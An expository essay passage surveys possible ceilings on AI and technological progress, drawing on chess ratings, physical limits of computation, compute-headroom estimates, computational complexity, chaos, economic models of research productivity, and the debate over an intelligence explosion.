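Chess is the opposite case, in which ability has a limit but the scale doesn't. Elo ratings are the standard measure of skill. A player rated D points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Elo ratings are therefore a form of log-odds, in which each 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, and the formula sets no maximum rating. But nobody can play better than perfectly, and even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistake.

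If a player scores at least 25% against every possible opponent, no opponent can be rated more than about 190 points higher. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of course notes, says it is plausible that the best current programs meet this condition if they vary their play a little. Perfect play would then be rated no higher than the 3800s, and the notes give 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range.

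Other estimates are similar. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, developed a way to rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, extended the line relating rating to average error until the error was zero, which gave a rating of 3571. He added that if a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against any opponent, there is a limit to how high an opponent's rating can be. By the Elo formula, that limit is just under 3600. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, gave a personal estimate of 4000, because chess is a draw with best play and a strong enough player can always hold that draw.

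The argument from draws is more convincing than the extrapolated lines. The Buffalo notes warn that the computer analysis behind such fits becomes unreliable above a rating of about 3100. One later fit put zero error at 3193, which is lower than the ratings of today's best programs. Another line, based on how often players choose the computer's top-ranked move, reaches 100% only above 5000. But strong programs pick the same best move only about 75% of the time, so perfect play would not score 100% on that measure.

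A perfect player's rating would also depend on its style and its opponents. If it picked at random among all moves that preserve a draw, it would beat strong programs less often than if it set them difficult problems. The rating of perfect play is therefore somewhat vague, but the ceiling certainly exists. It follows from the rules of the game, so people could have known about it before anyone plotted a rating. Proving theorems and writing software have no obvious equivalent of a perfect game.

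### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Time horizons have no fixed maximum, since there is always a longer task. Their weakness is that a task that takes people ten times as long need not be much harder for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian examined this using METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Their model gives each task a difficulty and each AI an ability, and the log-odds of success depend on the gap between the two. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the curve, and their version predicted results on unseen tasks better on all twelve scores they used.

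The curve was close to a straight line overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. An AI that improved steadily would seem to improve much faster while its horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes.

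Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted ability instead, rescaled to fit the same chart, the points nearly matched METR's. If ability in their sense grows steadily, the odds of success on any given task multiply by a constant factor in each period. In the same data, therefore, horizons grow exponentially, ability grows linearly, and the success rate on each task levels off towards 100%.

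METR's longest tasks take humans about 30 hours, and there is no reason to expect the near-straight relation to continue beyond that. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere past 30 hours, horizons will stall even while ability keeps growing at its old pace. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length, horizons will shoot up without any unusual improvement in the AI systems.

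## Limits set by physics, computation and unpredictability

The rules of chess limit how well it can be played, and the finite supply of matter and energy limits computing. A computer with n bits of memory can hold at most 2ⁿ different programs. On any fixed test, one of these programs does best, and better programming can't get that computer a higher score. A higher score requires a bigger computer, and people can't keep building bigger ones forever.

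The expansion of the universe appears to be speeding up, so distant galaxies will eventually recede faster than light and pass out of reach. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman consider a civilisation that sends machines in every direction at close to the speed of light to turn matter into energy and beam it home. They calculate that it could only ever collect about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules and process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits of information. Computing on the spot and sending home only the results would give about a sixth as much. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would grow by a factor of 10¹²⁰ in 600 years, so Moore's law can't last longer than that.

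The limit on past computation is of similar size. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. He estimated, using deliberately high figures, that all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed roughly 2 × 10³¹ operations.

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way around any limit on total computation. A civilisation could think more and more slowly as the universe cooled, using half its remaining energy in each period of activity and hibernating in between, so that a finite store of energy would power infinitely many thoughts. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), this fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, though Dyson later argued that analogue computers could save the core of the idea. The limit on all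 future computing therefore depends on present-day cosmology, which could change, but the limit on any one computer doesn't depend on it.

### Energy, speed and memory

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A computer that erases one bit in surroundings at temperature T must give off heat of at least

**E = k_B T ln 2**

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Experimenters have come close. In 2016 a team flipped a single magnetic bit for 44% more than the minimum. The minimum applies only to very slow erasure, however, and faster erasure costs more.

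Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information, such as resetting a bit to 0. Flipping a bit loses nothing, because flipping it again restores it. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps like this, so in principle it requires no minimum amount of energy. In practice, every computer makes errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits.

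Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass converted to energy, could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. Hans Bremermann had earlier calculated a limit of 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, but critics said he had misread the uncertainty principle. No one is likely to build Lloyd's machine, because its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees and correcting its errors would take about as much power as the Sun puts out. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit in each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

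Engineers run into practical obstacles long before they reach the fundamental limits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) finds that limits on moving information through space are tighter than limits on energy and time, because they include the delays in a chip's wiring. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) argues that most thinking about AGI neglects the physical reality of computation. If physics stops AI soon, it will be through practical obstacles of this kind, because the fundamental limits are still so far away.

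### How much room is left

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to measure how far AI is from those limits in terms of effective compute. They call their work a rough research note. They leave aside regulation and other human constraints, and accept that progress could slow long before it reaches the limits.

Davidson and his co-authors first estimated how much more efficient software could become. They estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. They assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ operations, on the supposition that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in the machine is worth as much as one in the brain, the machine learns 100,000 times less efficiently, which leaves at least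 5 orders of magnitude to gain. They added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because software could become more efficient than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they could learn from much better material, and their brains evolved without foresight and under biological constraints. This made 9 to 17 orders of magnitude in total, and they took the midpoint of 13.

Almost every step in the software estimate is a guess. The largest, 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, comes from work that Davidson had not yet published. A month later, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) used 12 orders of magnitude in its main text and 13 in its summary. That discrepancy is small compared with the original range, whose ends differ by a factor of 100 million.

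The estimate for chips is firmer, because it starts from Landauer's limit. Chips at the time performed about 10¹³ operations per joule. Davidson and colleagues supposed that each operation erases about ten bits. Eight are erased because two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, and about two more are erased in the intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude higher, which they treated as 6. The ten erasures are a rough estimate, and reversible computing could exceed the limit. But chips of the present kind can improve only about 200-fold, or 2 orders of magnitude.

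The last part is the number of chips, which they measured by the electricity available to run them. AI chips were using 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and they guessed that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's light from space would add another 9. Astronomers know the Sun's output well, but it is uncertain whether anyone could or would build the collectors.

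The total is 24 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 33 with the whole Sun's energy. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, 24 orders of magnitude would take 24 years. These totals measure an input to capability. Forethought converts them into jumps in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the recent relation between compute and capability continues, it estimates about 8 such jumps with energy captured on Earth and 11 with the whole Sun's.

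A target could be out of reach if capability rises too slowly as compute grows. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, according to *Summary*, an online digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Suppose that capability is 1 today and grows as 1 + ln C, where C is effective compute as a multiple of today's. Increasing effective compute by 24 orders of magnitude would then raise capability to about 56, and 33 orders would raise it to about 77. Reaching 100 would take 43. The formula sets no upper limit on capability, but capability would never reach 100 if the supply of compute were too small to allow that much growth.

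*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* (Hippke, 2021) argues that an AI might need ten times the power for a few more points of intelligence if computers can't beat Landauer's limit, intelligence grows more slowly than compute, and algorithms eventually stop improving. Hippke concludes that exponential growth would probably break down before a singularity. As a commenter replied, these assumptions imply only that growth breaks down at some point, which could be far above human ability. Hippke agreed that nobody knows where that point is. On a scale where the cleverest people score 200, the limit could be a thousand times higher or only 210.

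### Limits on any superintelligence

In their June 2026 report for Google DeepMind, Genewein and his co-authors list six kinds of limit that would apply even to ASI.

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light, Landauer's limit, and the bounds on the speed and memory of computers |
| Real time | Experiments on living bodies, economies or the weather can't be hurried unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them |
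| Manipulating matter | Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are conceivable but impossible to make |
| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements are imprecise, which limits prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems take impractically many steps, at least in the worst case |
| Logic | No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop |

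The list shows that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, but it doesn't establish how capable one could become. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the list is little help in predicting whether ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

They also describe a ceiling on intelligence itself, under one definition. The Legg–Hutter score is an agent's average performance over all tasks a computer could in principle present, with simpler tasks counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approach its performance from below as they use more compute. Brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for each equal gain. The score is also incomputable, so nobody can calculate exactly how far below AIXI people are.

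### The argument from the brain

Harris's reason for thinking that machines can be intelligent was that brains are made of atoms. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human brain is a physical system that obeys the laws of physics.
2. Human mental ability comes from what that system does.
3. So the laws of physics allow a physical system to have human mental ability.
4. Nothing in those laws restricts this ability to living tissue.
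5. So no physical ceiling on machines lies below human ability.

The brain also gives an estimate of the energy required. One of Hippke's commenters calculated that a person's brain uses about 3 megawatt-hours by the age of 20, which is a few hundred dollars' worth of electricity. A machine could be far less efficient and still be affordable.

Most critics of the argument attack the fourth premise, at least for digital computers. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that the statement is true, so no machine that follows formal rules can equal a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument and proposed that consciousness involves unknown physics that no computer can simulate, perhaps connected with the collapse of the quantum wave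 function.

The usual reply is that a person can see the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system as complicated as a brain. In 2026, AI on ordinary digital computers also constructed the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned earlier and proposed a proof, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Digital computers can evidently do much of what people do when they discover mathematical truths. Even if Penrose were right, his proposal would limit only digital computers, since engineers could still try to build other machines that used the same physics as the brain.

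A better objection is that something can be possible without anyone being able to find it. Hippke made a version of this point in reply to the 3 megawatt-hour figure, arguing that a brain starts from about 700 megabytes of DNA, which evolution took millions of years to write. The commenter answered that writing 700 megabytes into a memory would in principle take only a tiny fraction of a joule, and that the work evolution did to discover what to write has no bearing on what physics allows. That is correct, but people who want to build the machine also have to discover how to do it.

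Evolution produced intelligence with finite resources and without aiming at it. This is some evidence that engineers, who are aiming at it and can study brains, could produce it too. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because people would find themselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded no matter how unlikely that success was.

### Problems that take too many steps

Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle with n switches is to try all 2ⁿ settings. A computer a thousand times faster can handle ten more switches in the same time. All 33 orders of magnitude of extra compute would add only 110 switches. Encryption relies on this kind of growth. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take around 10⁷² years.

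Many useful problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, are *NP-hard*. A fast method that always solved one of them would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and such beliefs can be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the number of steps needed to solve one basic problem, 3-SAT, grows exponentially in the worst case. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of it. Even if the hypothesis is false, the number of steps may grow too fast to solve large cases in practice.

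In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern draws on Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold to reconstruct an argument that such problems will keep AI weak because most tasks that matter are hard in this sense. Even the best AI could therefore solve only slightly larger cases than people can, and the slightly larger rewards would make little difference in the long run. Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern answers that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself.

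Gwern disputes every step of the argument. Results about hardness mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, which people usually don't need. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Small advantages also add up. A chess engine that wins 94% of its games against the best human player wins about 99.8% of five-game matches. Brains also face the same limits. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that robots could surpass us without solving every hard problem quickly, because they would only need imperfect methods that are better than ours.

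Myhrvold's own examples weaken his argument, since he named chess and Go as successes for AI, and both are computationally hard when the board can be any size. Complexity is a serious barrier mainly where an approximate answer is worthless, as in the search for a cryptographic key, which fails if a single bit is wrong. It matters less in route planning, because a route 1% longer than the shortest one is still useful.

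### Chaos and noise

Some predictions fail for lack of information, however much computing power is available. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Each further 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement in precision.

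The atmosphere is even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest feature they can observe, they gain less extra forecasting time than before, and these gains add up to a finite total. The usual estimate of the limit for day-to-day weather is about two weeks, and it would apply even to a superintelligence with perfect software.

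Random noise sets a simpler limit. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and nothing observable distinguishes one toss from the next, the best possible forecaster is right 70% of the time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the error that even the best forecaster can't remove "irreducible error". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people are already close to this limit at some important tasks, including forecasting political events and persuading others to act against their own interests. It is hard to deny that such a limit exists, but how close people are to it has to be established separately for each task. A poor record isn't enough to establish this, because a forecaster who is right 60% of the time may have reached the limit or may have overlooked something.

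An AI that can't predict a system may be able to control it instead. Gwern cites a remark, usually credited to John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A driver can keep a car on the road without forecasting every gust of wind. But such control requires frequent measurement and the power to intervene, and nobody has either for a hurricane or an election.

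### Whether effort reaches the ceiling

A high ceiling does not guarantee that anyone will get near it. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that people will reach whatever ceiling exists unless they effectively stop doing science and developing technology. Under this "technological completion conjecture", they will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even a neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort is enough to develop it.

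Combined with the argument from the brain, the conjecture supplies the premise that Harris left out. Machines with human ability are possible, and people who keep going will eventually build whatever is possible and important. But Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be so hard to develop that even endless effort would never produce it, or people might never develop it although they could, even while research in general continues. An example of the first would be a machine that improves by 20 points, then 10, then 5, and never reaches 1,000, although a mind at that level is possible.

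Encryption shows that the first exception is a real possibility. The right 1,024-bit key for a lock can exist, but if searching is the only way to find it, even a quantum computer would need about 10¹⁵⁴ steps, roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. That is far more than the 10¹²⁰ bits that Krauss and Starkman allow for the whole future. A partly successful design for a mind, unlike a partly correct random key, works a little and gives its makers something to improve. Evolution relied on such partial successes. How far such improvements can go beyond the human level is unknown, because nobody has an example of a mind above that level to show that one is possible.

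Bostrom's conjecture also includes no timeline, so it would be equally true whether a capability took ten years or ten thousand to arrive.

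## Slowing without a ceiling: when each advance costs more research

How long a possible technology takes to arrive depends on how much research people do and how much progress each unit of research brings. Growth economists connect the two with a research production law:

**dA/dt = d·L^a·A^f**

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort (such as the number of researchers), and d is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent a accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The exponent f describes how existing technology affects further research. It is positive if existing technology helps, as microscopes and computers do, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries and the remaining ones take more work. If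 f is 0, the two effects cancel out.

Moving the terms in A to one side and adding up over time gives, for any f other than 1,

**A^(1 − f) = A₀^(1 − f) + (1 − f)·d·S**

where A₀ is the starting level and S is the running total of L^a. When f is below 1, A passes every level if S grows without limit, and has a ceiling if S is finite. So under this law, rising difficulty never creates a ceiling by itself, however negative f is. A ceiling appears only if the total supply of research is finite.

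With a constant number of researchers, the speed of progress depends only on A^f, so f determines the growth curve just as the exponent p did earlier. Growth follows a power law if f is below 1, is exponential if f is exactly 1, and is hyperbolic if f is above 1.

Now suppose that L grows at a rate n. The growth rate of technology is g = d·L^a·A^(f − 1), and with f below 1 it can stay constant only if L^a grows exactly as fast as A^(1 − f). That requires a·n = (1 − f)·g, or

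**g = a·n/(1 − f)**

If technology grows faster than this, difficulty rises faster than research effort and growth slows down. The reverse happens if it grows more slowly, so growth speeds up. Exponential progress can therefore continue as long as research effort grows exponentially, even though every advance is harder than the last.

### A ceiling that comes from shrinking effort

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asked what would happen if the number of researchers fell. In his model everyone has some chance of producing new ideas, so L is the whole population. The question was practical because a stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, and the United Nations figures he used were 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China and 1.3 for Italy and Spain.

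Let L shrink at a rate m, so that L = L₀e^(−mt). The total of L^a over all future time is then L₀^a/(a·m), which is finite. With a = 1 and a decline of 1% a year, all the research that people will ever do adds up to 100 years of work at today's pace. Putting this total into the equation for A^(1 − f), and writing g₀ for today's growth rate, gives the level that technology approaches but never reaches:

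**A\* = A₀·[1 + (1 − f)·g₀/(a·m)]^(1/(1 − f))**

If a = 1 and f = −2, roughly in line with estimates for the American economy, and g₀ and m are both 1%, then A\* is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59 times today's level. Technology improves every year forever but never doubles, even though no law of nature prevents it from doubling. It gets halfway to the ceiling in about 49 years. (Jones's text gives 85 to 133 years for this case and a similar one, but his formula gives 49 and 73.) Even with f = 1, where a constant population would produce exponential growth forever, a shrinking population leads to a ceiling at about 2.7 times today's level.

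Small differences in the supply of researchers can determine whether people reach a target soon, extremely late or never. In each row below, a = 1, f = −2 and technology initially grows at 1% a year.

| Number of researchers | Years to double technology | Years to raise it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 69 | 230 |
| Stays constant | 233 | 33,300 |
| Shrinks 0.4% a year | 677 | never (ceiling at 2.04 times today's level) |
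| Shrinks 1% a year | never (ceiling at 1.59 times today's level) | never |

A shrinking workforce doesn't always produce a ceiling. If the number of researchers fell to half of today's after one year, a third after two years, a quarter after three and so on, cumulative research effort would still grow without limit, like the sum of 1/n, but technology would take about 10¹⁰¹ years to double.

This kind of ceiling rises if the inputs recover. Jones says his results are not a forecast, and he lists several ways stagnation could be avoided: lower death rates, the spread of groups that have many children, or AI that produces ideas. But in a version of the model where families choose how many children to have, even the best policy leads to stagnation if society adopts it too late. If people also forgot old knowledge at a steady rate, living standards would fall instead of levelling off.

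### How quickly research gets harder

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, even if some of it paid for equipment.

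Their leading example is Moore's law. By 2014, keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A 2017 working-paper version with the same title (Bloom, Jones and colleagues) tests other ways of counting. The increase is eightfold on the narrowest industry-wide count of relevant research, and 352-fold counting only Intel and AMD. The 352-fold figure is a poor guide because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and had unusual room to grow.

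Progress also comes from new kinds of product. Steam power may run into diminishing returns just as electric power takes over. So Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole American economy, which includes new products. Research effort there rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in productivity (output for given inputs) fell somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Assuming a = 1, they estimate 1 − f at 3.4.

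Under that estimate, research productivity is inversely proportional to A^3.4, so once technology is ten times as advanced, each further 1% improvement takes about 2,500 (10^3.4) times as many researchers as it does today. At the historical growth rate of about 1.5% a year, the tenfold rise in A would take about 150 years and require research effort to grow by about 5% a year. Even if only one person in a thousand did research today, the number of researchers needed by the end would be two and a half times the world's present population. If research effort instead stayed at its present level, the tenfold rise would take about 49,000 years.

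These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If a is 0.75, the same evidence puts 1 − f at about 2, according to Jones. The number of researchers then has to rise about 460-fold, still far more than population growth is likely to supply.

For computer chips, 1 − f is only 0.2. Each advance made the next only slightly harder, but research productivity still fell quickly because the technology advanced 35% a year. Keeping up that pace after a tenfold rise in transistor density took only about 1.6 times as many researchers. Economists often express this relationship as the *returns to research*, written r, which is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When effort grows steadily, r equals a/(1 − f). It is about 0.3 for the economy and 5 for chips, so the rate at which ideas get harder to find varies.

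Research doesn't always get harder. On one measure, research on cotton yields became more productive between 1969 and 2009, as did cancer research from 1975 until the mid-1980s. But the general pattern of falling research productivity appears well beyond the American data. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes a study that found similar declines among firms in Germany and steeper ones in China. It also describes a 2020 thesis on machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu, which found that the number of researchers in computer vision rose about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress.

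### Harder by what standard

Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage. The economist's commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions this standard. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the latest doubling added about 32 million times as many transistors as the first. Given that much larger gain, needing about 25 times as many researchers is hardly surprising.

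Chip research has become far more productive when measured in transistors. Between 1971 and 2014, density rose by a factor of about 3 million and research effort by a factor of 18, so each researcher added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as in 1971. The objection doesn't hold for the economy as a whole, however. There, 1 − f is 3.4, so f is −2.4, and any f below 0 means a researcher's contribution shrinks even in absolute terms. Over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, it fell by a factor of more than ten.

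In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge to the economy-wide figures. They point out that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition between firms and much else. Fort and colleagues measured ideas by patents instead, using records of all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending went with 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also became more productive, and this link did not weaken over time. Instead, the part of growth that patents could not account for declined.

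Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms can patent smaller inventions or change what they choose to protect. Fort and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting citations and breakthrough patents, and found similar increases. They also found that patents per research dollar did fall among publicly listed companies, the group Bloom and colleagues had used for their firm-level results. Those companies hold a shrinking share of American patents.

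Research can also make firms more productive and still produce little lasting growth. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) presents a study of American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, which found that the effect of research on a firm's productivity rose sharply. Overall growth stayed flat, which the study attributes to rivals' inventions making each firm's research obsolete sooner.

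Both studies weaken the estimate of 3.4, which may partly reflect poor conversion of ideas into output. They matter less for technologies whose performance engineers can measure directly. Chip density, for example, doesn't have to be inferred from economic growth, and the 18-fold rise in effort behind it holds regardless of what happened to patents. Anyone forecasting a capability should therefore prefer a value of f from that technology's own record to one from the whole economy.

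### Rescher and Peirce on the end of inquiry

Long before economists measured how much harder research was getting, philosophers disagreed about where rising difficulty would lead. C. S. Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, believed that inquiry converges, and in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) he explained truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. In this view, science approaches its final answers through ever smaller corrections, as repeated measurements approach the true length of a rod.

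Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science has no end but becomes steadily more expensive, because researchers have already explored the temperatures, energies and distances that cheap instruments can reach and need more powerful ones to find anything new. He proposed that the number of routine findings grows in proportion to total work, while the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of that total. Suppose each tenfold increase in total work brings one first-rate discovery. If total work grows tenfold every 30 years, such discoveries arrive every 30 years. If yearly effort stays constant and the first comes after 10 years, the second comes in year 100 and the third in year 1,000, so they become very rare but never stop.

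Rescher's law is close to the economists' law but measures progress in different units. When effort grows exponentially and f is below 1, technology (A) also grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. If each first-rate discovery multiplies A by a fixed factor, exponentially growing effort produces such discoveries at a steady rate under both laws. On the economy-wide estimate, a tenfold increase in cumulative research roughly doubles A.

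Peirce's picture is also compatible with logarithmic returns. The error in an average falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many. The estimate converges on a fixed value, while the number of correct decimal places grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of measurements. In an 1879 note on the economy of research, Peirce observed that additions to knowledge cost more and are worth less as an investigation goes on.

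The two men's real disagreement was over the value of late discoveries. Peirce saw them as refinements, while Rescher thought they could be as important as earlier ones and could overturn them. The history of physics favours Rescher. Relativity changes the predicted path of a cricket ball by an immeasurably small amount, but it replaced Newton's account of space and time, and physicists needed it to understand nuclear energy. Peirce's view fits better when a technology depends on a single quantity. For example, knowing the strength of steel to a tenth decimal place wouldn't help engineers build a longer bridge.

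### Chalmers's intelligence explosion

If machines could do research, their improvement might offset the rising difficulty. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore improve on any machine that people could design, including itself, and its successor could do the same. Chalmers's 2010 paper, the source of the proportionality thesis, formalizes this argument. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence in his demanding sense.

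1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++, within centuries.

Chalmers includes an exception in each step for defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. For the first premise, he goes beyond the argument from the brain and holds that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough for the simulation to be AI. Good's reasoning supports the third premise, but it shows only that each machine can design a better one, not how much better, so Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis.

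Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", which involves no gain in intelligence. If machines double their own processing speed with every two subjective years of work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. He accepts that physics would cut this short.

The four-year sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took twice as much as the last, the extra speed would exactly cancel the extra difficulty, and a doubling would come every two years. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues fall on both sides of this twofold increase. If speed became harder to improve at the rate that chip density did, each doubling would take about 15% more work than the last, and infinitely many would still fit into 4.7 years. On the economy-wide estimate, each would take more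 than ten times as much work as the last, so the first doubling would take 2 years, the second about 11 and the third about 56. The machines' speed would still have no ceiling in this model, but it would not become infinite in a finite time.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect self-improving machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. Some models of the growth that would follow are extremely fast. In one from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

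Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it. The most important is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves rather than from who works on them.

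He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. He then cites physical constraints. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Finally, he doubts intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

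Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in ability between Turing and an ordinary person was fairly small, but was enough for Turing to design a computer when an ordinary person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, and it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. The example also equates intelligence with skill at design, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

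Both criticisms of the Turing example succeed, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support. Thorstad's wider case is weaker as an argument for a ceiling. Under the research production law, a field with f below 1 never runs out of discoveries the way a pond runs out of fish. Drug approvals also depend on how much testing regulators demand, so they are an uncertain guide to how hard the science has become. And a process with one slow part still benefits when other parts speed up. Thorstad doesn't claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible. He concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder progress a little beyond present knowledge, which could be enough for machines to overtake people if they start close to the human level.

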